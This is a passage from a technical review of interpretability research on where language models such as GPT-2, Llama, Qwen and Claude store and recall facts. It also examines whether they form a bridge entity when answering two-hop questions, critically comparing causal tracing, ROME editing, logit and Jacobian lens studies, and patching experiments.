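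The averages also hide differences between names. When the model completed a sentence about where Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered, it relied on the hidden states at "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on those at "Electric". For Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows". A study that examines only the last token of the subject will miss this kind of recall.

### Early or middle?

Papers differ on how deep this site is. Meng and colleagues place it in the middle layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) cites the same work as evidence about early layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) calls the layers "early/middle" and reports a matching result in a two-layer toy model, where the first MLP sublayer had a larger effect than the second. The first layer makes up half of that model's depth.

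The table converts layer numbers to depth by dividing each layer's position, counting from 1, by the number of layers in the model. Meng and colleagues count from 0, so their layer 15 is the sixteenth layer.

| Finding | Model and layers | Layers in the paper | Depth | The paper's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effect of restoring the subject's hidden state (Meng and colleagues) | GPT-2 XL, 48 | 15 | 33% | Middle |
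| Best ten-layer window of MLP outputs at the subject position (Meng and colleagues) | GPT-2 XL, 48 | 13–22 | 29–48% | Middle |
| Best ten-layer window of attention outputs at the last position (Meng and colleagues) | GPT-2 XL, 48 | 28–37 | 60–79% | Late |
| MLP sublayers inspected for words related to the subject (Geva and colleagues) | GPT-2 XL, 48 | 1–20 | 2–42% | Early |
| Most attention heads whose weights link subject and answer (Geva and colleagues) | GPT-2 XL, 48 | 24–45 | 50–94% | Upper |
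| Greatest concentration of attention's effect at the subject position (Choe and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 28 | Fourth | 14% | Early |

The MLP sublayers that one paper calls "middle" overlap heavily with those the other calls "early." If GPT-2 XL's layers are divided into thirds, the recall site spans the boundary between the shallow and middle layers, with more of the best MLP window in the middle third. The same layer numbers could therefore be cited correctly in support of either description.

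### GPT, Llama and Qwen

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and both papers tested only GPT-type models. Choe and colleagues repeated the experiments on 17 models: five GPT models, three Llama models, five Qwen2.5 models, and four distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are Qwen or Llama models trained further on a larger model's output. For each model, they sampled 100 facts that it completed correctly and focused on the last token of the subject.

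The study used three tests. The restoration test follows Meng and colleagues. The severing test also restores a clean hidden state, but it resets the output of one type of sublayer to its corrupted value and measures how much of the gain from restoration disappears. The knockout test adds no noise and instead sets the outputs of five consecutive attention or MLP sublayers to zero. It then measures what share of the model's top 50 tokens is close in meaning to words from Wikipedia text about the subject.

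The table shows which early sublayers stood out in the restoration and knockout tests. It also gives the loss of effect from severing the layers where each type's influence was most concentrated.

| Model | Restoration | Severing attention | Severing MLP | Knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLP | 31% | 70% | MLP |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MLP | 11% | 89% | MLP |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Attention | 8% | 84% | Attention |
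| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Attention | 0% | 84% | Attention |

In the knockout test, Llama 3.1 8B and most of the other GPT models also had the largest drops when Choe and colleagues blocked early MLP sublayers. In Llama 3.2 3B and most of the Qwen models, early attention sublayers mattered more. Among the distilled models, the one based on Llama 8B depended on early MLP sublayers, the one based on Qwen 14B depended on both types, and the one based on Qwen 7B gave inconsistent results. The paper plots the drops but doesn't list their sizes.

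Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store facts in early attention more than GPT models do. The severing test doesn't support this, because it identifies early MLP sublayers in every family, including Qwen. They argue that attention gives information several routes through the model, so severing one has little effect, and that the knockout is the better test because it removes the outputs completely. This explanation is plausible, but they adopted it after the tests disagreed.

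Early attention may also matter because it joins the parts of a name. It is the only way for information from "Mitsubishi" to reach the token "Electric", so blocking it could prevent the model from identifying the company, wherever the facts about it are stored. Choe and colleagues checked this with 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens. The restoration test still showed more early attention in the Qwen-based models, so joining the parts of a name can't be the whole reason. But the check used restoration, not knockout. In a corrupted run, a clean attention output may restore the subject's identity rather than a fact about it, even when the subject is a single token.

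Llama 3.2 3B complicates any explanation based on model families. In the knockout test, it depended on early attention, while the larger and smaller Llama models depended on MLP sublayers. However, the restoration test showed no clear contribution from attention at the same position in Llama 3.2 3B. Choe and colleagues also compared MLP width, number of attention heads, type of attention and vocabulary size, but none of these predicted which type of sublayer mattered more.

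Some of the variation could come from the tests. A window of five layers is 10% of GPT-2 XL but 31% of Llama 3.2 1B, so the same knockout removes three times as large a share of the smaller model's layers. In the main severing experiment, the "early" range of layers 0 to 15 covers a third of GPT-2 XL and all of Llama 3.2 1B, although an appendix extends the experiment to every layer. The knockout score also measures how closely the output relates to the subject, not whether the model answers the prompt correctly.

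The claim about shallow layers depends more on depth than on whether attention or MLP is responsible, and in almost all the models the large effects were in early layers. The dispute over attention and MLP matters more for changing a fact, because most editing methods change MLP weights.

### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

Meng and colleagues used editing to test their conclusion from causal tracing. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of an MLP sublayer, W, as the memory. The activations of all the units together form a key k, and Wk is the value that the sublayer returns. To replace "Seattle" with "Paris" as the location of the Space Needle, ROME proceeds as follows:

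1. It runs the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the activations at the last token to get the key k*.
2. It searches for an output v* that makes the model predict "Paris", while changing its general description of the Space Needle as little as possible.
3. It changes the matrix so that k* now returns v*:

   Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

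The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs other associations as little as possible. Multiplying Ŵ by k* cancels the denominator and leaves Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*.

Meng and colleagues made 7,500 such edits to GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the old one in nearly all the edited prompts and in 96.4% of the paraphrases. For related subjects that should not have changed, the original answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. Edits carried over to paraphrases best when made at the last token of the subject and around the 18th layer, close to the peak in causal tracing. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that these MLP sublayers store the facts.

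Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, dispute that inference. They point out that a successful edit at the traced location doesn't show whether the edit had to be made there, whether another location would be better, or whether editing works better where the tracing effect is stronger. They found that where causal tracing locates a fact does not predict where editing it works best.

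An edit can change a model's answer even at a layer that didn't store the original fact, because every layer adds to the same hidden state. If the original layers still add "Seattle", an edit elsewhere can add enough of "Paris" to outweigh it while leaving the old association intact. ROME searches directly for a vector that produces the new answer, so its success shows that a layer can hold the fact but not that it did so before the edit.

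Meng and colleagues compared averages, so a weaker form of their result could still hold despite this objection. The layers with the largest tracing effects over many facts may also be the best ones for ROME on average, even if tracing one fact doesn't show which layer is best for editing it. However, the same agreement would appear if certain layers were generally better for editing, so it is weak evidence about where facts are stored.

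Their own tests of other editing methods strengthen the objection. When they changed a fact by fine-tuning a single layer, a search on 50 facts led them to choose layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. When they also limited how far the weights could move, they chose layer 0 in both models. If the best layer to edit were where the model stored the fact, changing the editing method shouldn't move it from layer 21 to layer 0 in GPT-J.

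Causal tracing is still evidence about recall. It shows that the hidden states at the subject position affect the answer, and that this effect depends on MLP sublayers. But the layer where the effect peaks is not necessarily the layer whose weights store the fact.

### Recalled early, stored early, stored only early

The survey's statement that shallow layers store and recall facts can mean three things, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

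The best-supported claim about shallow layers is that recall begins there. Information about the subject builds up at its last token from the early layers onward, and removing early sublayers damages that information in the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. Recall then continues in later layers. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP sublayers that contribute to recall extend well into the middle third of the model, and attention mostly extracts the answer in the second half.

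It is harder to establish whether the shallow layers also store the facts. Removing early MLP outputs, like switching off Engram's table, could have removed stored facts or only stopped the model from identifying the subject. Geva and colleagues found that the extraction rate rose greatly at all positions between the input embeddings and the output of layer 1. For words outside the subject, it rose from 0.05 to 0.59. Words such as "is owned by" carry no facts about Beats Music, so at least some of the earliest layers' contribution must be general processing.

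The most direct sign of storage comes from the MLP values themselves. Geva and colleagues looked at the values that contributed most to the subject's hidden state in layers 1 to 20 of GPT-2 XL. In layer 4, a shallow layer, one value favoured "violin", "opera" and "composer" for the composer Leonard Bernstein, and another favoured "hockey" and "NHL" for the hockey player Brett Hull. These words are not in the prompts. They describe a general field more than a particular fact, though, and in the example for Beats Music, the value that favoured "Apple" was in layer 20. The examples are hand-picked, and Geva and colleagues did not measure how common such values are.

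*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), which the survey cites for this claim, uses 32 embedding tasks to compare how well hidden states from different layers represent text. It mainly finds that intermediate layers often give better representations than the last one, and *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) also cites it for an advantage of intermediate layers. Scores on embedding tasks don't identify the weights that hold a fact, so they are not evidence of storage. The other paper the survey cites for the claim, by Yang and colleagues, doesn't locate facts in the weights either.

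Attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer, provide evidence that models do not store facts only in their shallow layers. Geva and colleagues found that the heads' weights linked a token of the subject's name to the answer in 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and in 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. For instance, a head in layer 37 linked "iPod" to "Apple".

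Some of these links look more like guesses from a name than stored facts. One head connected "Sven" with "Swedish", which will often be right for a person called Sven but isn't knowledge about a specific person. The method is also approximate, since it applies the weights to input embeddings rather than to the hidden states the heads receive. Still, Geva and colleagues found a link from "Chicago" to "Illinois" in layer 43, which is hard to describe as anything but a fact.

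Two-hop questions give another reason to doubt that facts are stored only in the shallow layers. If a model is asked about the spouse of the singer of "Imagine", and "John Lennon" becomes available at "Imagine" only after the shallow layers have run, those layers would be too early to supply the fact about his spouse in the same pass. The model would need access to that fact in later layers.

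## Do models form the bridge entity when they answer in a single pass?

A model can know who performed "Imagine" and whom John Lennon married, and still fail to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap. They took the two-hop questions for which a model knew both facts separately, and measured how many of those questions it still got wrong:

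gap = (both facts right, two-hop question wrong) / (both facts right)

*Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the gap was about 40%. The gap didn't shrink in larger models, because their single-hop answers improved faster than their two-hop answers.

### Accuracy without written steps

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested open models with reasoning switched off. They built questions from chains of one to six Wikidata facts, using relations with a single value, such as director or birth year. For example, "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" has two hops. They tested each model only on chains for which it could recall every individual fact. They also removed chains in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that weren't neighbours in the chain. This excludes many shortcuts, but not associations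 that a model has learned from text and Wikidata doesn't record.

DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered between 37% and 64% of the two-hop questions, so their compositionality gap was 36% to 63%. This is no clear improvement on 2022, but the newer questions are different and probably harder, because they leave less room for shortcuts. With four or more hops, none of the models answered more than 12% of the questions, and with six hops they answered 2% to 6%.

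The same models answered every two-hop question when the prompt contained the facts. Detkov and colleagues gave the entities invented names in this condition, so that memory couldn't help, and mixed in sixteen decoy chains. A single pass is evidently long enough to chain two facts of this kind. The difficulty lies in chaining facts that the model has to recall, since it must then produce the bridge entity itself before later layers can use it. (Even with everything in the prompt, performance depends on the task. Given a random network as a list of links, the three models could name a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time.)

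More familiar facts give much higher scores. In Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of 50 two-hop prompts, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Text about spiders often mentions both webs and eight legs, so a model might complete some prompts like this one by association. The result shows that a model can be very good at easy two-hop questions, but it doesn't show how accurate models are on two-hop questions in general.

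Accuracy alone doesn't show whether models form the bridge entity. A model may answer correctly through a shortcut, or it may recall Lennon but answer wrongly because it fails to recall his spouse.

### Measuring the two hops separately

Yang and colleagues tested each hop inside three LLaMA-2 models, using 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. For the first hop, they used the logit lens at the subject position to define an entity recall score:

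EntRecˡ(e₂) = log softmax( norm(xˡ) W_U )[first token of e₂]

Here xˡ is the hidden state after layer l, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output step, and W_U is the matrix that turns a hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A value closer to zero means stronger recall.

"Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?" compares the score for "Stevie" in "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with its score in a prompt that doesn't describe Stevie Wonder. The second prompt either replaces "Superstition" with "Thriller" or replaces "the singer" with "a plagiarist". If describing Wonder made no difference, the score would be higher in the original prompt about half the time.

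The second version is the stricter test. A model that had only learned to associate "Superstition" with "Stevie" could pass the first without processing the word "singer", but the association would not help it pass the second, because it would be equally available in both prompts.

For the second hop, Yang and colleagues tested whether stronger recall of Wonder made the model treat the two-hop prompt more like "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They compared the model's probabilities for the next token after each prompt:

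consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

In this formula, p₂ and p₁ are the predictions for the two-hop and one-hop prompts, and H is cross-entropy, which is lower when the first distribution gives high probability to outcomes that are likely under the second. Consistency is higher when the two predictions are more similar, so a model can score high even if it is wrong about Wonder's mother.

They then changed the hidden state at one layer in the direction that increased the recall score fastest:

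x̂ˡ = xˡ + α ∇EntRec(xˡ)

The test counted how often a tiny increase in α from zero raised consistency. The table gives the highest rate at any layer.

| Test | Chance | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the bridge entity raises its recall (song changed) | 50% | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Describing the bridge entity raises its recall (relation changed) | 50% | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Raising recall increases consistency | 50% | 64% | 65% | 61% |

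In the largest model, the first-hop rates were 26 to 28 points above chance, while the second-hop rate was only 11 points above. Scale helped with the first hop but not the second, and Yang and colleagues suggest this may explain why the compositionality gap doesn't shrink in larger models. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly interprets later studies as showing that higher layers often don't use a bridge entity the model has retrieved correctly.

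Even the 11 points are a poor measure of the effect's size, because the test records only whether consistency rises or falls and counts a negligible rise the same as a large one. Because the test changes one layer at a time and considers only one possible route to the answer, it could also underestimate how often models use the bridge entity.

In the 7B model, both hops succeeded together on at most 46% of prompts when the song changed and 38% when the relation changed, compared with 25% by chance. If success on one test had nothing to do with success on the other, rates of 71% and 64% would produce about 45%. So the prompts on which the model recalls the bridge entity seem no more likely to be the ones on which recall helps. (The comparison is approximate, because the two rates peak in neighbouring layers.)

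Results vary widely between types of question, which the averages don't show. The abstract says the two-hop route operates in more than 80% of prompts for certain types. However, Yang and colleagues used a threshold of 64% (80% of 80%) for both hops together. At most 12 of the 52 types passed it, and that was in the 70B model when the song or other named entity was changed.

The survey by Zhu and colleagues cites this paper to support the claim about shallow layers, but the paper's layer numbers fit poorly with that claim. When the song was changed, recall in the 7B model became clearer with depth and peaked at layer 31, the last of its 32 layers (the paper counts from 0). At that layer, the recall score only measures whether the model would write "Stevie" immediately after "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'". No attention sublayer remains to carry the name to the end of the prompt,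 so recall there cannot help the model answer. When the relation was changed, recall peaked at layer 20. The effect on consistency exceeded chance in middle and late layers and peaked at layer 30.

### Supplying a missing entity

If a model fails because it hasn't formed the bridge entity, supplying the entity should help. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, tried this on GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers, and GPT-2 Large, with 36. For "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of", the missing entity is the Great Barrier Reef. They turned its name into a vector and added it to the output of one attention sublayer:

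aˡ_new = aˡ + τ B W_Uᵀ

B is a vector with ones for the tokens of the name and zeros for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by W_Uᵀ, the transpose of the output matrix, gives a vector that points towards those tokens, and τ sets its strength. In GPT-2 Small, an injection at layer 9 raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%.

Over whole datasets, the best injections raised the average probability of the right answer by up to 424%, but a large percentage increase can be a small absolute one. On 1,000 automatically generated prompts, GPT-2 Small gave the right answer an average probability of 0.00086 before injection, and a 424% increase would still leave that below 0.5%. The model gave equally low probabilities on the one-hop versions of these prompts, so in many cases it probably hadn't learned the second fact. On the 106 handwritten prompts, which are more informative,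 the right answer had an average probability of 0.157 when the prompt named the entity and 0.087 when the prompt described it.

Sakarvadia and colleagues also injected common words, which usually lowered the probability of the right answer, so not just any disturbance helps. A better control would have been the name of a different reef, since almost any phrase connected with Australia might make "Australia" more likely. Even if the injected name does work as a bridge entity, the experiment shows only that the model can use one that a researcher supplies, not that it forms one by itself.

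### Where two-hop answers go wrong

Li and colleagues studied the same failures by examining the wrong answers LLaMA-2 7B gave when it could recall both facts. They found several common patterns in a sample of 200 two-hop examples from MQuAKE, a multi-hop question dataset, and inspected one example of each pattern with the logit lens at the last position.

| What the model had to name | Its answer | Bridge entity in the logit lens | Share |
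|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality of the performer of "I Feel Love" | United Kingdom or Italy | Donna Summer doesn't appear | 15% |
| Head of state of the country where ORLAN is a citizen | France | France appears, but weakly | 36% |
| Capital of the country where "Work from Home" originated | Los Angeles or New York | The United States appears only at the last layer | 14% |
| Home country of Giorgio Chinaglia's sport | Italy | Association football appears, but weakly | 12% |

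Li and colleagues attribute all of these errors to a bridge entity that is missing, too weak or formed too late. The percentages show how common each kind of wrong answer is, but the logit-lens readings come from one example of each kind. The largest group of errors also fits the explanation poorly. A model that answers "France" when asked for the French head of state has found the bridge entity well enough to output it. Li and colleagues point out that "France" was less prominent in the middle layers than when the question named the country, but the more obvious failure is in the second hop, from the country to its head of state.

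For Chinaglia, an Italian footballer, the model seems to have skipped the sport and gone straight from his name to Italy. The logit lens results were similar for the prompt "the home country of Giorgio Chinaglia", which supports that interpretation.

To test whether the bridge entity affects the answer, Li and colleagues tried to remove it from the hidden state at the last position. They set the logit-lens scores of its tokens to the lowest score in the vocabulary, left the other scores unchanged, and calculated a hidden state to match the edited scores. They report that removing the entity in the middle layers affected the probability of the right answer, and conclude that the entity has a causal role.

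The calculation can only find the closest fit to the intended removal, because a hidden state in LLaMA-2 7B has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Lowering the score for "France" will also change the scores of tokens with similar output vectors, which may include "French" or "Paris". If the answer is one of those tokens, its probability could change even if the model never used the bridge entity to reach it.

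### Patching the attention sublayers

Li and colleagues then looked for the sublayers responsible. They ran the model on a two-hop question and on its second hop alone, for example "What is the home country of association football?" They replaced sublayer outputs in the first run, one at a time, with the corresponding outputs from the second. Replacing attention outputs at layers 18 and 19 of 32 raised the probability of the right answer most noticeably. These layers matched those where removing the bridge entity had an effect.

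Their repair method, CREME, is based on this. It makes a ROME-style edit to the output matrix of the attention sublayer, using the matrix's input during the two-hop question as the key and its output during the one-hop question as the new value. The two-hop question then produces the attention output that the model would have had if the prompt had named the bridge entity.

The patch may work for another reason. According to Geva and colleagues, when a model recalls a fact, attention at the last position extracts the answer from the subject's hidden state. The output copied from "What is the home country of association football?" may therefore already contain "England", in which case the patch supplies the answer instead of the bridge entity.

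However, the edit also improved answers to other two-hop questions that shared the first hop. If it had stored only "England", it shouldn't have helped with questions about other properties of association football. So at least part of what it changes probably concerns the bridge entity, although the output could contain both that entity and "England".

### Replacing Texas with California

A stronger experiment changes the bridge entity without changing the question. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The correct answer is Austin, and the bridge entity is Texas.

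In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a substitute for the model's MLP sublayers from 30 million units called features. Many features respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas, which makes them easier to interpret than the original units. For each prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how features activated one another on the way to the answer. The graph for the Dallas prompt contained the expected path, in which Dallas features activated Texas features, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed the Texas features.

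Because the substitute reproduces the model imperfectly, the researchers tested the path in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model then named other state capitals. When the researchers instead suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

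The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a shortcut from Dallas would have kept favouring Austin. The change to Sacramento therefore shows that the model can use the represented state to choose the capital. The replacement had to be stronger when the substitute entity wasn't a US state, which suggests that such entities fit this path less naturally.

This is the clearest example of a model using a bridge entity, but it doesn't show how common the process is. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. They also suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation, a state that may not occur in ordinary use.

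### The same replacement on 50 questions

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* repeats the idea with a simpler tool and more questions. The Jacobian lens corrects the logit lens for changes in how different layers represent information. At each layer, it first multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix Jₗ:

lens(h) = softmax( W_U norm(Jₗ h) )

Jₗ is an average over 1,000 texts of how small changes at layer l affect the final hidden states at the same position and later ones. If Jₗ left h unchanged, the result would be the ordinary logit lens. Each word in the vocabulary then has its own direction at each layer, and a researcher can exchange two words by exchanging how much of each direction the hidden state contains:

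h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The columns of V are the two directions, c holds the amount of each, and σ swaps the two amounts. Everything outside these two directions stays the same. On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

Across the 50 two-hop prompts, the experimenters swapped the bridge entity for a random alternative of the same kind. The answer that matched the new entity became the model's top choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

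The direction for "ant" might already contain some of the answer "6", which would make the result misleading. To check, the experimenters also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the bridge entities took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers, which would be unexpected if both swaps worked by inserting the answer.

A further experiment with 90 prompts shows that the model may use only a small part of a readable representation. The experimenters made a probe for each bridge entity by averaging hidden states from other prompts that implied it. Only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance lay along a small set of Jacobian-lens directions, but swapping that part changed the answer to the expected one in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder produced the expected answer in 28% of trials, and this fell to 6% when the experimenters held the lens directions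 for the bridge entity at their original values. A probe can therefore detect a bridge entity mostly from parts of the hidden state that have little effect on the answer.

Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position had a larger effect. The heaviest version reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the two-hop prompts from nearly perfect to nearly zero. This is weaker evidence about bridge entities than the swaps, because it removes whichever concepts are strongest. The same treatment also lowered Sonnet 4.5's TriviaQA score well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5, so the damage wasn't specific to combining two facts.

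### The layers involved

The experiments that identify particular layers place their effects in the middle or deep thirds of the models.

| Evidence | Model | Layers | Part of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest recall rate, relation changed (Yang and colleagues) | LLaMA-2 7B, 32 layers | 20 | Middle |
| Highest consistency rate (Yang and colleagues) | LLaMA-2 7B, 32 layers | 30 | Deep |
| Great Barrier Reef injection (Sakarvadia and colleagues) | GPT-2 Small, 12 layers | 9 | Deep |
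| Attention patches (Li and colleagues) | LLaMA-2 7B, 32 layers | 18 and 19 | Middle |
| Range in which the Jacobian lens reads lasting, abstract concepts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38–92% of depth | Middle and deep |

The first third of the layers does not appear in this table, but this is only moderate evidence against shallow layers forming the bridge entity. The logit lens is unreliable in those layers, and the Jacobian lens's output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5. The Anthropic researchers acknowledge that the Jacobian lens could be missing information there.

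They also looked for the boundary by blending the input embeddings of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the hidden state changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the model's depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This test doesn't use the lens, so the boundary is probably a real feature of the model. But the prompts name the countries, and unblended country names became readable after only a few layers. The test doesn't show how early a model can form an entity that the prompt only describes.

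How to interpret a layer number also depends on the token position where the effect was measured. Li and colleagues studied the last position. The hop-by-hop account predicts that the bridge entity reaches this position only after attention carries it from the subject position. An effect there at layers 18 and 19 is therefore compatible with the model having already recalled John Lennon at "Imagine" in a shallower layer.

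## Does it matter how early the bridge entity is formed?

If a model correctly forms the bridge entity "John Lennon", but only after the layers that hold the fact about his spouse have run, it can't use that fact in the same pass. This would explain the compositionality gap. Biran and colleagues proposed this explanation for text, and Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) applied a version of it to questions about images in *Too Late to Recall*.

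### From the song to the spouse

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, choosing bridge entities with many recorded facts. They tested four LaMA models and two Pythia models. For each model, they removed the questions it could answer by a shortcut, which they found by running each question with one part missing. If a model completed "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", they dropped the question for that model. This left about 70,000 to 74,000 questions per model. The filter doesn't remove questions that a model answers by treating "spouse of the performer" as one relation and going straight from the song to Ono, because that route needs every part of the question.

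They then took two samples of questions for each model. The right-answer sample had 172 to 656 questions per model, where the model correctly completed both the two-hop question and its first hop. The wrong-answer sample had 202 to 595 questions per model, where the model knew both facts separately but failed to combine them.

They looked for the bridge entity by applying Patchscopes to the subject position after every layer. For each of these states, they tried every layer of the second prompt as the insertion point and generated three continuations each time. If any continuation named John Lennon, they counted him as present at the layer the state came from. They looked for the answer in the same way at the last position. The table gives the average first layer at which each was found when the model answered correctly, and that layer's depth as a share of the model's layers.

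| Model | Layers | Bridge entity at the subject position | First sign of transfer to the last position | Answer at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 (28%) | 12.8 (40%) | 16.2 (51%) |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (19%) | 15.5 (39%) | 16.9 (42%) |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (28%) | 10.2 (32%) | 13.5 (42%) |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (34%) | 29.1 (36%) | 30.7 (38%) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (17%) | 11.9 (37%) | 14.1 (44%) |
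| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 (14%) | 11.2 (31%) | 13.5 (38%) |

The bridge entity becomes readable, on average, within the shallowest third of the layers in five models and at the edge of that third in LLaMA 3 70B. This is the best evidence for the survey's claim that shallow layers resolve bridge entities. It covers only the questions where Patchscopes found the entity, which were 46% to 75% of those the models answered correctly.

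The result seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found that recall in LLaMA 2 7B peaked at layer 20 or 31, depending on the test. The results probably differ because the studies used different tools. In LLaMA 2 13B, Biran and colleagues could decode the bridge entity from two groups of layers. They could decode it from shallow-layer states when the second prompt had layers left to process them. They could decode it from deep-layer states almost only when they inserted those states after the final layer, which is nearly the same as using the logit lens. So a model may represent Lennon early in a form that the logit lens can't decode.

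To detect the transfer, they combined three signs. They blocked attention from the subject position to the last position, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the model lost the right answer. They also checked whether the bridge entity was the top token in a sublayer's output at the last position, and searched for it there with Patchscopes. At least one sign appeared in 78% to 97% of the right answers. Blocking attention is the least specific of the three, since a direct association between "Imagine" and Ono would also have to pass from the subject position to the last position. With Patchscopes, they found the bridge entity itself at the last position in 34% to 75% of the right answers. In three of the LLaMA models, it appeared there later, on average, than the answer did. This is some evidence against the hop-by-hop account, although the two averages cover different questions.

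The final step seems to rely more on MLP sublayers than on attention. When all six models answered correctly, the predicted token was the top token in an MLP output more often (18% to 69% of questions, depending on the model) than in an attention output (10% to 29%). In the LLaMA models, this first happened in the deep third of the layers on average, for example at layer 33 of 40 in LLaMA 2 13B. If these sublayers are recalling the second fact, the deep layers must contain it.

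### Is the bridge entity later in wrong answers?

If forming the bridge entity late causes failures, it should appear later when the model answers wrongly than when it answers correctly. It did in four of the six models, but it appeared slightly earlier in the other two.

| Model | First layer, right answers | First layer, wrong answers | Difference as a share of depth | Bridge entity found, right answers | Bridge entity found, wrong answers |
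|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | +0.6% | 56% | 41% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | −0.8% | 49% | 48% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | +9.4% | 46% | 46% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | +2.6% | 63% | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | −1.6% | 75% | 78% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | +3.6% | 73% | 61% |

Only LLaMA 3 8B shows a large difference, and the paper gives no margins of error. The two samples also contain different questions, which can shift these averages a lot. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same Patchscopes set-up on LLaMA 3 8B with two-hop questions from MQuAKE. The bridge entity first appeared at layer 4.6 on average, over four layers earlier than Biran and colleagues found. Liu, Liu and colleagues warn that continuations from shallow layers can be random and name a common entity, such as a country, by accident. When they kept only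 the 10% of continuations most similar to the questions, the average rose to 6.3.

How often the bridge entity appears is at least as informative as when it appears. Patchscopes found it in 41% to 78% of the cases the model answered incorrectly, not far below the rate for correct answers, so many failures occur even though the model has formed the entity. The gap is larger for the final answer, which Patchscopes found at the last position in 71% to 86% of the correct cases and 33% to 65% of the incorrect ones. Some of that gap is inevitable, because the model was about to produce the right answer only in the correct cases. But the gap is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that the second hop is weaker.

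Attention could also read the subject position too early, before the bridge entity has formed. In LLaMA 3 8B, the first sign of transfer in wrong answers came at layer 7.5, more than four layers before the bridge entity became readable. In right answers, it came just after the bridge entity became readable. LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 70B show the same reversal, but in the other three models the bridge entity came first even in wrong answers. The test was also more likely to detect transfer early in wrong answers, because any change in the generated text counted as an effect of blocking attention. For right answers, blocking attention counted only if it made the model answer incorrectly.

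Even if the bridge entity reliably forms earlier when the model answers correctly, the timing may not be the reason. A model may identify a famous performer earlier and also store more facts about him, which would produce the same pattern even if timing had no effect. A researcher has to change the timing to test whether it affects the answer.

### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues tried to do this by giving a late hidden state another chance to pass through earlier layers:

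1. They run the model on a question it gets wrong and save the hidden state at one position after a source layer, for instance layer 20.
2. They run the same question again and replace the hidden state at the same position in an earlier target layer, for instance layer 5, with the saved one.
3. The model continues from there and generates an answer.
4. They repeat this with other pairs of source and target layers, and count the question as repaired if any pair produces the right answer.

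The saved state may already contain "John Lennon". If a shallow layer holds the fact about his spouse, it now receives Lennon as input and can supply "Yoko Ono". This adds no outside information, unlike the memory injections by Sakarvadia and colleagues, in which the researcher supplies the name.

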